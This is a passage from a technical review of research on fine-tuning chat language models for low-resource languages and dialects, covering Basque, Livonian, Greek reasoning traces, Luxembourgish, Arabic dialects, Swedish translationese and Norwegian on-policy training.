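For two weeks they invited Basque speakers to type in prompts and compare the replies of two models. About 1,680 people took part and made 12,890 judgements, most of them by people with high or native proficiency. The participants judged content and language separately, and gave an overall verdict when the two conflicted. To turn these choices into scores, Sainz and colleagues assigned each model $i$ a strength $s_i$, such that the probability of people preferring model $i$ to model $j$ is

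$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}$$

The arena score is $1000+400\,s_i$, so an average model gets 1,000. On this scale, a model with a 300-point lead wins 68% of comparisons. The factor of 400 comes from chess ratings, where the same lead would mean 85%. The table gives the overall scores, with 90% confidence intervals that extend roughly 10 to 20 points each way. A dash marks a recipe that would have repeated another or produced no chat model.

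| Training data | From the base model | From the Basque base model | From the English chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 722 |
| Basque text | – | – | 942 |
| English examples | – | 1005 | – |
| Basque examples | 896 | 991 | 918 |
| English and Basque examples | 915 | 1008 | 936 |
| Basque text and English examples | 1017 | 1005 | 1038 |
| Basque text and Basque examples | 985 | 982 | 1050 |
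| Basque text and both sets of examples | 1025 | 1022 | 1050 |

Plain Basque text made the biggest difference. Training the chat model on it together with English examples raised the arena score by 316 points and average accuracy on 14 Basque benchmarks from 51.8% to 64.2%. Models trained on translated conversations but none of the Basque text had arena scores below 940. For a developer who can obtain only one, a large collection of Basque news seems more useful than a large collection of translated chats, even for building a chatbot.

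Starting from the English chat model also helped. With every set of examples, it scored 21 to 68 points higher than starting from either base model, once the training data included Basque text. This is a little surprising because the English examples were sampled from that same chat model, and earlier work had found that a base model trained on such samples could roughly match the original chat model in English. The base models didn't match it in Basque, so Meta's training must have given the chat model something useful that the base models didn't gain from the sampled conversations.

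English examples helped even a model that could already chat in English. Trained on Basque text alone, it scored 942, apparently because so much plain text weakened its chat behaviour. Adding English examples raised the score to 1038, but average benchmark accuracy rose only from 62.7% to 64.2%. A developer who relied on benchmarks might have concluded that the examples weren't worth including.

The translated examples did little to improve the quality of the Basque. When judged on language alone, the models that started from the chat model and were trained on Basque text scored 1036 with English examples, 1034 with Basque ones and 1038 with both. For the two base models, replacing English examples with Basque ones lowered the language score by 25 and 32 points. Translationese may be part of the reason. Still, the result is surprising if a model learns to converse in Basque from Basque conversations,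 because the models trained only on English examples produced Basque at least as good as those trained only on Basque ones.

Sainz and colleagues then scaled up one recipe to 70 billion parameters. They started from the chat model and trained it on Basque text and English examples, but not on their Basque examples. They compared the resulting model with the two best-known commercial models of the time.

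| Model | Content | Language | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter Basque model | 1127 | 1083 | 1141 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1150 | 1082 | 1153 |
| GPT-4o | 1183 | 1093 | 1188 |

GPT-4o's replies had better content, but the differences in language were within the margin of error.

Safety behaviour also carried over, at least partly. Given harmful requests in Basque, the 8-billion-parameter model that began as a chat model violated the safety rules in 24% of cases, compared with 44% for one that began as a base model. The 70-billion-parameter model violated them in 4%. The test had only 50 prompts, some of them harmless. Meta's original 8-billion-parameter chat model scored 8%, but this was because it understood so little Basque that its replies were often incoherent and therefore safe.

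### Where this leaves the strong claim

If "lacked conversation" means conversation in the target language, the strong form of the claim predicts that no amount of fine-tuning could have made the 70-billion-parameter model converse well in Basque. Its Basque text came mainly from news, encyclopaedia articles and web pages, and its new example conversations were in English. Basque speakers still rated its language as equal to that of the best commercial models. The claim's opponents only had to show that fine-tuning on Basque example conversations could work, and this model didn't need any.

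The web crawls probably include some Basque forum threads, but nobody knows how many because Sainz and colleagues did not sort their corpus by register. A defender of the claim could fairly point to these threads, but if a few are enough, the claim once again applies to almost no language.

A better objection is that the arena didn't measure casual conversation. Participants judged whether the Basque was good. Requests to an assistant often call for a paragraph of information, which a model trained on news should be able to write, so a Basque version of the reply about lamb soup and "the aforementioned guest" might have scored well. Participants also compared models only with each other, so a model could match GPT-4o without sounding like a person speaking Basque.

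The language scores may not measure only language, either. Adding English examples to the chat model's Basque text raised its language score from 974 to 1036, though those examples could hardly have taught it Basque. They may have kept the model from becoming incoherent in long replies, or participants may have rated the language higher when they liked the content. The second effect can't explain the 70-billion-parameter model's result, because participants rated its content clearly worse than GPT-4o's but its language about equal.

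These results concern only conversation in the target language. Llama 3.1 was pre-trained on English web text, and Meta had trained its chat version on conversations before Sainz and colleagues began. Leaving out Basque examples did not undo that earlier training. A model like TypewriterLM has no modern English chat behaviour to carry over, so the Basque result cannot show whether fine-tuning could teach it that behaviour.

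### Languages with much less text

Basque is well documented compared with most small languages. *LLMs for Extremely Low-Resource Finno-Ugric Languages* (Purason, Kuulmets and Fishel, 2024) describes chat models for Võro, Komi and Livonian. About 30 people can communicate in Livonian, and its training text was 2.6 million characters long, perhaps the length of five novels. All of it was in separate sentences, so it contained no connected Livonian documents or conversations.

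Purason and colleagues adapted Llama 2 7B to Võro, Livonian and Komi. They continued its pre-training first on Estonian, Finnish, Latvian and Russian, which are related to the three languages or have influenced them, and then on the three languages themselves. They fine-tuned it on examples in larger languages and 1,000 machine-translated examples in each of the three. Speakers rated replies to prompts from real chatbot users, about half of which had a follow-up question. They found the new models more natural than GPT-3.5-turbo in all three languages, more helpful in Komi, and roughly as helpful in Võro and Livonian. GPT-3.5-turbo is a weak baseline, since it could barely translate into Livonian or Komi, but the new models matched or beat it after training on very little text in the three languages.

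When asked to translate a Russian sentence into Komi, the models also often copied out the Russian. Adding 250 translation examples in each direction raised the BLEU score from 3.2 to 15.2. But the base model had already scored 16.0 with five examples in its prompt. It could translate into Komi about as well before fine-tuning as after it, though a test of only the chat model without the added examples would have suggested that it didn't know the language. The 250 examples mainly got it to use this ability.

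### Zero Greek traces out of a thousand

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) gave Greek questions to released models from Alibaba, OpenAI and Nvidia. They call these models "base", but the companies had already trained them to chat and reason.

They measured the Greek share of a trace $t$ by counting letters, after removing code and formulas:

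$$g(t)=\frac{\text{Greek letters in }t}{\text{Greek letters in }t+\text{Latin letters in }t}$$

A reasoning trace counted as Greek if its share of Greek, $g(t)$, was at least 0.9. In a test of 1,000 questions, no trace met this threshold. The median share was 0.33, because the models typically reasoned in English while quoting parts of the Greek question. Alibaba's Qwen model still produced no traces that counted as Greek when it was told to reason in Greek.

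Kirouane and Petrocheilos then fine-tuned the models on 118,092 examples, about half of which contained reasoning. For most of the reasoning examples, they had a commercial model solve a translated question from scratch in Greek and kept its reasoning only if the final answer was right. The four fine-tuned models they released reasoned in Greek on 97.4% to 98.1% of the Greek questions.

In their first attempt, the researchers trained a version of Qwen to reason only in Greek. When told to use English, it still reasoned in Greek on all but a few Greek questions, and it produced no English traces in 1,000 attempts. To fix this, they paired each Greek problem and trace in the training data with an English original. Models trained on these pairs reasoned in the language of the question, whether Greek or English.

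Before the jump from 0% to 98%, the models already had most of the parts needed to reason in Greek. They could understand the Greek questions, write answers in Greek, and reason in English. The count of zero Greek traces is also weak evidence about whether they could have reasoned in Greek with some encouragement, because Kirouane and Petrocheilos had the models choose the most probable token at every step. Under that rule, if a trace could open in English with probability 0.6 or in Greek with probability 0.4, it would open in English every time.

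The same caution applies to conversation. A model that never produces casual Basque may have learned a lot of casual Basque from quotations in news stories, and how people banter from English, without its training ever leading it to combine the two.

Fine-tuning may also have taught the weaker models some Greek. On 58 short grammar tests marked by another language model, Nvidia's two models improved from 12 to 29 correct and from 13 to 27, and OpenAI's improved from 32 to 40. Qwen went from 41 to 42. A separate test covered the polite and familiar forms of address, which help distinguish registers in Greek. All the models usually produced the right form before fine-tuning, and the changes afterwards were small.

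### How much a random seed can change

None of the fine-tuned models was more accurate than its starting model on the main Greek reasoning benchmark, so Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent weeks building five more sets of training data. Then they trained one Qwen configuration three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the added parameters and the order of the examples. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point spread was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, so most of the differences they had been trying to explain could have been due to chance. The share of Greek in the traces was the same in all three runs.

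They estimate that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 training runs for each recipe, which few people working on a small language can afford.

Sainz and colleagues trained each recipe once, so the confidence intervals in their Basque arena reflect chance in the voting but not in the training. An advantage of 316 points is surely real. The drop of 25 points from switching to Basque examples could be due to an unlucky training seed, although a similar drop for both base models makes that somewhat less likely. The advantage of starting from a chat model is better supported because it appeared in all six comparisons.

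### What reinforcement learning repaired

SFT left the Greek version of Qwen with several faults. In 24% of cases it didn't put its answer on a final line in the requested form, and in 3.5% the answer leaked into the reasoning trace. If a user asked a question in Greek but told it to reason in English, it did so less than half the time.

SFT is poorly suited to correcting such faults because it only makes good examples more probable. A model's own bad habits may never appear in the training data, so SFT doesn't directly penalise them. On-policy training does, because it scores the model's own outputs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had Qwen attempt each of 2,000 prompts eight times, and a program scored every attempt for a correct answer, the right format and finishing within the limit. Further versions added rewards for using the right language and following instructions about language. A control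 version used random rewards.

| Version of Qwen | No answer line | Answer in the trace | Obeys "reason in English" |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 24.1% | 3.5% | 44.8% |
| Random rewards | 22.1% | 3.6% | 44.1% |
| Rewards for correct, well-formed, finished answers | 2.5% | 0.0% | 48.8% |
| With added rewards for language and obedience | 2.8% | 0.02% | 53.9% |

The control matters because other researchers have found that some models improve even with random rewards. Random rewards produced no improvement here, so the gains must have come from the useful rewards. The two format faults almost disappeared. Obedience improved by only 9.1 points, short of the 15 that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had set in advance as the threshold for calling it trainable. The rate of reasoning in Greek remained high, at about 98%, even without a reward for it.

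More SFT might have fixed some of this too. OpenAI's model left out the answer line in 70% of cases, and adding a small number of well-formed examples to its SFT data reduced that to 26%. The reinforcement learning results come from one model and one run per reward, but the changes in format are so large that random seed variation is unlikely to explain them.

It was easy to reward the model for including an answer line or writing its trace in the right alphabet, because a program can check both. But no simple program can check whether a reply sounds like something a Greek speaker would say to a friend.

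### Example conversations made from news

Developers can get examples in the target language without translation by having a strong model write them from existing text. In *LuxIT*, Valline, Lothritz and colleagues (2025) did this for Luxembourgish, which has about 600,000 speakers. They used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to turn articles from Wikipedia and the broadcaster RTL into questions and answers. They then fine-tuned 14 existing chat models of up to about 14 billion parameters on the 227,507 pairs that remained after filtering.

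Twelve of the 14 models improved overall on Luxembourgish language exams, which include questions about transcripts of conversations. The average gain was 5.4 percentage points, but two of the smallest models got considerably worse. On the conversation questions, Microsoft's Phi-4 gained 25.8 points, so examples made from formal articles can help a model understand conversation.

But understanding a transcript is much easier than taking part in a conversation. Valline and colleagues didn't test open-ended conversation, and they acknowledge that their data may lack conversational flow, dialect and informal style. This is partly because they chose to leave out about 1.2 million readers' comments from RTL, four times the number of news articles in the RTL material. The comments were short and might contain bias, typing mistakes and bad grammar. Yet they may have been the most useful part of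 the collection for teaching a model how people in Luxembourg write to each other.

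## Arabic dialects: everyday speech that is seldom written

Readers' comments are even more useful in Arabic, because they are among the few places where people write the way they talk. Arabic speakers grow up with the dialect of their region and learn Modern Standard Arabic later, mostly at school. They use the standard language for news, books and official business, and the dialect for nearly everything else, a division linguists call diglossia.

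The two varieties can differ greatly. *AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2024) gives the sentence "I want to tell you something very good" in standard, Egyptian and Jordanian Arabic, and the three versions have no word in common. The dialects also differ from each other. *AL-QASIDA* cites an estimate that Moroccans and Egyptians understand each other about as well as speakers of Spanish and Romanian do.

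A corpus can therefore contain billions of words of Arabic but very little of the dialects people speak. Dialect text comes largely from social media, forums and song lyrics, and it has no standard spelling. Training data from the Arabic web includes some of this text, so Arabic shows what happens when conversational language is scarce rather than absent.

### One request, answered twice

One of the *AL-QASIDA* researchers tried to chat in Egyptian Arabic with GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model. It understood the Egyptian but replied in standard Arabic. When asked to speak Egyptian, it produced three words of dialect and then returned to standard Arabic. Later the researcher asked about its interests, got a reply in standard Arabic, complained about particular words in it, and asked again. This time GPT-4o replied in Egyptian. The table compares parts of the two replies about its interests,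 in simplified Latin spelling with literal translations.

| Standard reply | Egyptian reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| *uhibbu musa'adat an-nas* ("I love the helping of people") | *bahebb asa'id en-nas* ("I love I-help people") | Egyptian adds *b-* to the present-tense verb and follows it with another verb instead of a noun. |
| *astamti'u bi-qira'at al-kutub* ("I take enjoyment in the reading of books") | *bahebb a'ra kutub* ("I like I-read books") | Egyptian uses the plain verb "like" again. |
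| *la tataraddad fi tarh ayy su'al* ("do not hesitate to pose any question") | *iza fi haga tehebb te'rafha, 'ulli* ("if there's a thing you'd like to know, tell me") | *Haga* is the everyday Egyptian word for "thing". The standard word is *shay'*. |

Both replies answer the question in good Arabic, but only the second sounds like someone chatting. It was GPT-4o's seventh reply in the conversation.

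### Understanding a dialect and producing it

Robinson and colleagues tested nine models on eight national dialects, and measured understanding and production separately. For understanding, they had models translate dialect into English, and asked native speakers whether replies did what a dialect prompt requested. For production, they checked which variety the model wrote, both when the prompt was in dialect and when an English prompt asked for a dialect. Two classifiers supplied the score for a reply $y$ and a country $C$:

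$$\text{ADI2}(y)=P(y\text{ is dialect})\times P(y\text{ is from }C)$$

A reply that is 75% likely to be dialect and 80% likely to be Egyptian scores 60%. A reply in pure standard Arabic scores close to zero, however good it is.

Almost all the scores for dialect prompts were below 50%. When the request was in English, only GPT-4o scored above 13%, and in only half the dialects. Most failures were replies in standard Arabic rather than a neighbouring dialect. Yet the native speakers, two Egyptians and a Syrian, found that the chat models usually fulfilled the requests and wrote fluently. Their fluency ratings didn't fall when the replies were more dialectal, so the models seemed able to write dialect well when they did use it.

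Translation scores were also higher from dialect into English than the other way round. This is weaker evidence of a gap, because dialects, unlike English, have no fixed spelling, and a good translation into dialect can lose marks for spelling a word differently from the reference.

Putting five example exchanges in the prompt raised the dialect scores of Cohere's Command-R+ model on every kind of text tested. The examples changed none of the model's parameters, so they must have brought out an ability it already had. Command-R+ had also become less dialectal during its chat training, since the base model scored higher on dialect prompts. But the base model often repeated its prompt and carried out requests badly, and Llama 3.1 did about equally well before and after chat training. Robinson and colleagues concluded that post-training can bias a model against dialect, and this evidence supports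 no stronger claim.

### Chat models for Moroccan and Egyptian

In *Atlas-Chat*, Shang, Abdine and colleagues (2024) built the first chat models specifically for an Arabic dialect, Moroccan. They fine-tuned the chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 on 458,000 examples. Claude had translated about 161,000 of these from English, and many of the rest were translation and sentiment-labelling tasks. They did no continued pre-training because they couldn't find enough Moroccan text. As a partial substitute, they cut Moroccan stories from a website into 49,000 beginnings and continuations for SFT.

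| Test in Moroccan Arabic | Gemma 2 9B, chat | Atlas-Chat 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, no examples in the prompt | 36.0% | 58.3% |
| Exam questions, three examples | 56.4% | 59.3% |
| Reading comprehension, no examples | 31.3% | 74.3% |
| Reading comprehension, five examples | 69.2% | 79.4% |
| Translation (BLEU), no examples | 0.9 | 28.0 |

On the two comprehension tests, a few examples in the prompt raised the original Gemma's scores by most of the amount that fine-tuning did. The model could evidently already understand Moroccan, and much of the apparent gain from fine-tuning came from getting it to answer in a usable form. The 27-point gain in translation is harder to interpret. Shang and colleagues found that the unadapted models wrote standard Arabic or a mixture when asked for Moroccan. Gemma was tested on translation without examples, so it is unclear how much of the gain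 came from learning Moroccan and how much from learning to use it when asked.

The same group did have enough text for Egyptian. In *Nile-Chat*, Shang, Abdine and colleagues (2025) continued pre-training the Gemma 3 base models on 1.15 billion words, 829 million of them from transcripts of audio and video. They chose transcripts because Egyptian is mainly a spoken language. They then fine-tuned on 1.85 million examples and finished with DPO, partly because the fine-tuned model kept mixing English into its replies and handled requests for a particular tone badly.

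The 12-billion-parameter Nile-Chat scored 32.2 BLEU on translating short sentences, against 5.2 for Google's own chat version of the same network. On Egyptian exam questions they scored 62.6% and 61.6%, so the gains were again much larger in writing than in knowledge. The gains can't be credited to the transcripts alone, because the researchers didn't train a version without the continued pre-training, and Nile-Chat also had four times as many fine-tuning examples as Atlas-Chat, a newer starting model and a different dialect.

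### SFT with and without dialect text first

AMIYA, a 2026 shared task in which teams competed to adapt models to five dialects, produced something closer to that comparison. Gaber, Allam and colleagues (2026), in *MBZUAI at AMIYA Shared Task 2026*, fine-tuned existing chat models directly. They also continued pre-training base models on standard Arabic, English and dialect text, then gave them the same fine-tuning. Most of the SFT examples were translations. The table gives ADI2 scores for dialect prompts, averaged over Egyptian, Moroccan, Palestinian, Saudi and Syrian, from trial runs on 30% of the data.

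| Model | Base | Chat | Chat, then SFT | Base, then dialect text and SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar | 37% | 11% | 32% | 33% |
| Qwen3 | 29% | 6% | 27% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 | 17% | 21% | 32% | 19% |

Fanar, an Arabic-focused model, and Qwen3 produced far less dialect as chat models than as base models, and SFT restored most of the loss. Training on dialect text first made no visible difference to Qwen3 and little to Fanar, although Fanar reached 39% when the researchers shuffled the standard, English and dialect text together instead of putting the dialect last. For Llama, SFT alone worked much better than training on dialect text first. But the two methods start from different models, so the last two columns differ in more than the dialect text. Llama's own chat training may have helped more than anything Gaber and colleagues added to the base model.

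Further fine-tuning could also undo the gain. ALLaM, another Arabic-focused chat model, scored 67% on Egyptian after 30% of the training and 27% at the end. Fanar, which had been through continued pre-training, stayed at about 68% throughout. But Gemma 2 had been through the same continued pre-training and finished at 36%, so continued pre-training didn't reliably prevent the loss.

Gaber and colleagues submitted only chat models with SFT for human evaluation. These models received the best ratings of any team for adequacy in all five dialects and for fluency in four. *Maastricht University at AMIYA* (2026) reports the best fluency result in the fifth dialect, Moroccan, from a model trained on plain dialect text as well as translations. This is weak evidence for training on plain text, since the two systems also started from different networks.

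Native speakers have judged SFT by itself more directly. In *Saudi-Dialect-ALLaM* (2025), Saudi annotators gave a fine-tuned ALLaM 69% for correct dialect and 75% for fluency. AceGPT, an Arabic chat model without this fine-tuning, got 29% and 32%, though the annotators rated the two almost equally on doing what the prompt asked. AceGPT is a different network, so the difference isn't purely an effect of fine-tuning. No panel of native speakers has yet compared the same base model with and without training on dialect text before SFT.

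### Why a model that understands dialect replies formally

Sallouh, Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?*, found no sign that five models handle dialect by converting it internally to standard Arabic. They compared the models' internal representations of matching sentences in standard Arabic and 25 city dialects. If standard Arabic were the hub through which the models processed dialect, words from the dialects should have resembled their standard counterparts unusually strongly. They didn't, and no other variety acted as a hub either. The sentences were all from the travel domain and the researchers call their findings exploratory, but the results suggest that the models handle dialect in some other way.

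The model may have read too little dialect to write it. If so, examples in the prompt should help little, any dialect it does produce should be poor, and adding plain dialect text should achieve what no amount of SFT can. For Egyptian and Moroccan, the evidence so far is against this explanation. It is more plausible for finer distinctions between dialects. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model moderately improved its fluency but left its register scores low, and attributes the low scores to too little supervised data.

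Gaber and colleagues also suspect that missing text lowers scores, because Syrian scored much lower than Egyptian despite having seven times as many translation examples. However, the models they chose for both dialects had no continued pre-training, so the volume of continued pre-training can't explain the difference. The metric may explain part of it, because Syrians, Jordanians and Palestinians share many sentences. If a classifier splits its probability evenly among the three countries, a perfect Syrian reply scores only 33%. Robinson and colleagues also reported scores by region to allow for this.

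**Tuning data in the standard language.** Robinson and colleagues suggest that developers' example conversations are mostly in standard Arabic and official in tone. If so, chat training should make a model use less dialect, and SFT on dialect should reverse the change. Both happened with Fanar and Qwen3, so this is the best-supported explanation, although Llama is an exception. However, a base model continues its prompt, so it may stay in dialect only because it is carrying on in the user's voice, as the first Faroese reply did. To test this, someone could fine-tune two copies of one base model on the same conversations, one in standard Arabic and the other in dialect. A large difference in the replies would favour the tuning data as the explanation.

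**Graders may prefer formal replies.** In preference training after SFT, people or judge models may reward the reply that sounds more educated. If so, the model should still reply in dialect after SFT but stop doing so after preference training, and graders should choose the standard version when shown the same reply in both varieties. The comparisons above can't test this because they compare base models with finished chat models and include no models from the stages in between.

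There is some reason to suspect that judge models at least ignore dialect. In the *Nile-Chat* evaluation, Claude was the judge and was instructed to consider Egyptian linguistic norms. It preferred Google's Gemma 3 chat model to a reference model 92.6% of the time and Nile-Chat 95.6% of the time, a small difference given how much better Nile-Chat had done at translation. But the reference model may have been too weak to separate them. Preference training can also favor dialect. *NUS-IDS at AMIYA/VarDial 2026* (Gollapalli, Hakam and colleagues, 2026) used a dialect classifier to choose the preferred replies for reinforcement learning.

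Sallouh and colleagues mention spelling as another possible cause. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the standard form of the next word and 0.2 to each of three spellings of the dialect form. Software that always picks the most probable option will write the standard form, even though the dialect spellings total 0.6. If this effect is large, replies should become more dialectal when the software samples words in proportion to their probabilities, or when developers use one spelling throughout the training data.

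## How fine-tuning data and training method affect fluency

A chat model can sound unnatural because its base model never learned how people talk to each other in the language, or because it learned this but lost it in fine-tuning. Fanar and Qwen3 seem to have lost some of their Arabic dialect in fine-tuning, since their base versions wrote more of it than their chat versions. A developer needs more text in the missing register to fix the first problem, but different fine-tuning to fix the second.

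Testing the base model can show whether fine-tuning made the wording stilted. If the base model gives natural wording a higher probability than stilted wording, and the fine-tuned version doesn't, then fine-tuning did the damage. If the base model already gives stilted wording the higher probability, it had little fluency for fine-tuning to damage.

### Translated examples

When a model fine-tuned in a small language lacks fluency, translated training data is the first likely cause to consider. Native speakers have written few example conversations, and there is seldom a chat model fluent enough to write more. Developers therefore usually machine-translate English examples, which takes little computing time. Kunz (2026), in *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly*, translated 456,780 conversations into Swedish with 144 hours of GPU time.

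A translation can be grammatical and still sound wrong. The linguist Martin Gellerstam introduced the term "translationese" for this in 1986, in a study of Swedish novels translated from English. These examples come from Kunz:

| English | Translationese | Natural Swedish |
|---|---|---|
| "Let us take a look" | *Låt oss ta en titt* | *Kom så kollar vi* ("come, then we check") |
| "I enjoy drawing" | *Jag njuter av att rita* | *Jag tycker om att rita* ("I like to draw") |
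| "We only have money for noodles" | *Vi har bara pengar till nudlar* | *Vi har bara råd med nudlar* ("we can only afford noodles") |

Literal translation sometimes changes the tone as well. According to *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026), "get well soon" sounds like a command when translated word for word into Swedish.

Translationese probably harms conversation more than encyclopaedia articles. Kunz points out that formal writing tends to differ less between languages, and that many of the natural alternatives to translated phrasing are more common in speech. A translated greeting, for example, is often poor Swedish, while a translated sentence about the boiling point of water may be fine.

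Translation can fail more badly in the smallest languages. When Purason and colleagues translated examples into Võro, Komi and Livonian, they had to discard those whose output overlapped too much with the original text. They also asked speakers whether each translated answer still satisfied its instruction. An English request for a word that rhymes with "cat", for instance, makes no sense once the answer is translated.

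### Swedish before and after fine-tuning

Kunz used minimal pairs to test models before and after SFT on translated examples. One set contrasted 479 Swedish idioms with plausible variants. For example, Swedes compare apples and pears, so the variant had apples and oranges, as in English. Another set contrasted translationese with natural Swedish, using pairs from a popular book on the subject. To make the comparison fair, Kunz kept only pairs with the same number of tokens in which the natural version was clearly better. This left 98 pairs for the small models and 134 for the large one.

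The two small models had 135 million parameters each. One was trained only on Swedish, and the other was trained on English first. The large model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that AI Sweden, a national research centre, had trained further on Scandinavian text. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model assigned the better sentence a higher probability, before and after SFT, where guessing would score 50%.

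| Test | Small, Swedish only | Small, English first | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (words swapped or deleted) | 90.0 → 86.4 | 95.8 → 93.9 | 98.6 → 98.2 |
| Word choice (learners' errors) | 77.2 → 72.6 | 85.6 → 80.6 | 90.2 → 87.5 |
| Idioms | 63.2 → 48.5 | 81.8 → 68.4 | 94.1 → 88.9 |
| Natural Swedish over translationese | 58.2 → 50.0 | 69.4 → 50.0 | 82.1 → 59.7 |

The large model's grammar hardly changed after SFT, but its preference for natural Swedish mostly disappeared. It chose the natural version in 110 of the 134 pairs before SFT and in 80 afterwards, where guessing would get 67. Both small models fell to exactly the level of guessing. SFT clearly damaged preferences that the models already had.

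The damage also came early in fine-tuning, so using fewer translated examples may not prevent it. Learning the preference for idiomatic wording had taken much longer. Llama 3 had over 95% of its final accuracy on grammar before AI Sweden's training began, but it needed 5,325 of the 18,833 training steps to get that close to its final accuracy on translationese. Kunz suspects that idiomatic wording is slow to learn because people use it more in speech than in writing. If so, models for a language whose written record is mostly news and law would learn natural wording poorly and then lose part of it when fine-tuned on translated examples.

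However, Kunz did not fine-tune any model on examples that Swedes had written. Some of the loss of fluency may therefore come from the examples' formal, technical style, which Kunz also mentions, rather than from translation. Kunz told the translating model to make the Swedish as natural as possible, and a check of 20 conversations found little obvious translationese. Either such a check misses the problems that reduce fluency, or translation caused only part of the loss.

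### One Norwegian model, trained in two ways

The best comparison of training methods comes from a study of Norwegian. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that would follow instructions in Bokmål, the more common written form of the language, and keep the fluency it had gained from Norwegian text.

The researchers started from NorMistral 11B, a base model made by further pre-training Mistral Nemo 12B on Norwegian. They fine-tuned it for one pass on LIMA's 1,000 English examples, which taught it the chat format in 31 training steps. They then trained two versions of the resulting model, both using No Robots, a set of roughly 10,000 human-written English examples.

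For the SFT version, they translated the prompts and responses with Tower-Plus, a translation model with 72 billion parameters, and trained on the translated responses. For the on-policy version, they used the translated prompts but none of the translated responses. At each step, the model wrote eight responses to each of 128 prompts, and a judge gave each response a score $r_i$ from 1 to 10. Training then used the score relative to the other responses to the same prompt:

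$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

A response with a positive $A_i$ became more probable, and one with a negative $A_i$ became less probable.

The judge was the official chat version of Mistral Nemo, which writes rather poor Norwegian. It scored replies on correctness, style, safety, reasoning and length, using the original English response as a reference. The criteria included whether the tone was suitably casual and the text easy to read, but not fluency as such. A reply in English to a Norwegian prompt could get at most 2.

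Five native speakers then compared the responses that the two versions and the judge itself gave to 100 prompts. They were asked to consider only how natural and grammatical the Norwegian was. The table shows how often the model in each row beat the model in each column, with ties counting as half a win.

| Model | Against on-policy | Against translated SFT | Against Mistral Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|
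| On-policy | – | 67.5% | 91.8% |
| Translated SFT | 32.5% | – | 87.5% |
| Mistral Nemo, chat | 8.2% | 12.5% | – |

Annotators judged the on-policy Norwegian version more fluent in about half of the comparisons and the SFT version more fluent in about one in six. They rated the remaining third as equally fluent. Samuel and colleagues attribute most of the difference to occasional translationese in the SFT version. For example, when asked to describe the Eurovision Song Contest, it wrote that countries compete *på en natt i mai*, a literal translation of "on a night in May". Norwegian omits the *på*.

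The training method mattered less than the Norwegian text in the base model's pretraining data. Even the version trained on translations beat Mistral Nemo in 87.5% of comparisons. In the Basque experiments, too, plain Basque text helped far more than any choice of examples.

Samuel and colleagues did not train a version on responses written by Norwegians, so their experiment shows that SFT on translations damages fluency, but not whether SFT on good Norwegian would too. The experiment also doesn't test small talk. They chose the prompts with the longest reference answers, so the annotators probably read explanations more often than casual chat.

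### Judges, translation systems and the first stage

Samuel and colleagues trained a model to score fluency so that they could test other choices without hiring annotators each time. They trained it to score corrected sentences from language learners' essays above the originals, and Norwegian sentences above versions translated into English and back. When the annotators had agreed on which text was more fluent, the model's scores matched their choice 85.5% of the time. They built the model from NorMistral, so it may give higher scores to text that NorMistral-based models tend to write, but it ranked the three models in the same order as the annotators.

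Models trained with eight different judges were almost equally fluent, scoring between 92.1 and 94.2, although the judges' own fluency scores ranged from 39.0 to 84.2. The least fluent judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, trained a model that scored 93.1. The correlation between a judge's fluency and that of the model it trained was 0.067. A correlation from eight cases means little by itself, but the narrow range of the models' scores is stronger evidence that the judge's fluency had little effect. A lucky random seed is also unlikely to explain the on-policy advantage, because all eight models scored higher than the version trained on translations, which scored 85.7.

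The next table shows what happened when they changed the first stage or the translation system.

| First stage | Next stage | Fluency score |
|---|---|---|
| English LIMA, 1 pass | On-policy | 94.2 |
| English LIMA, 2 passes | On-policy | 93.2 |
| English LIMA, 4 passes | On-policy | 92.8 |
| Translated LIMA, 1 pass | On-policy | 91.0 |
| English LIMA, 1 pass | SFT, translated by Tower-Plus (72.7B) | 85.7 |
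| English LIMA, 1 pass | SFT, translated by MADLAD-400 (10.7B) | 82.4 |
| English LIMA, 1 pass | SFT, translated by NLLB-200 (3.3B) | 75.5 |
| English LIMA, 1 pass | SFT, translated by Seed-X (7.5B) | 73.4 |
| English LIMA, 1 pass | SFT, translated by OPUS (0.1B) | 68.2 |

A poor translation system can reduce fluency far more than any of the other choices. No translation system in the table came close to the on-policy results, although a better one might. Translating only the 1,000 LIMA examples lowered the final score by about three points, even though on-policy training followed. Extra passes through the English examples made smaller differences, which could be due to chance.

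Because of the English examples in the first stage, the model often answered short Norwegian prompts in English, so its fluency score began at 87.5. After 50 steps of on-policy training it always replied in Norwegian, and the score stayed near 93. The model could already write Norwegian, and the judge's penalty for English was enough to make it reply in Norwegian.

### Why on-policy training preserves fluency

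SFT makes the example responses more probable, including their mistakes. If the examples contain the translation error *på en natt i mai*, learning to write it lowers the loss, because the loss does not distinguish translation errors from what the developer wanted to teach.

On-policy training works only with what the model writes itself. Samuel and colleagues also penalised the model for drifting away from its starting version, $p_0$. They measured the drift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they separate. Ignoring the rescaling of scores, training tries to maximise

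$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If training could reach the best possible solution, the model would give each response the probability

$$p^*(y\mid x)\propto p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

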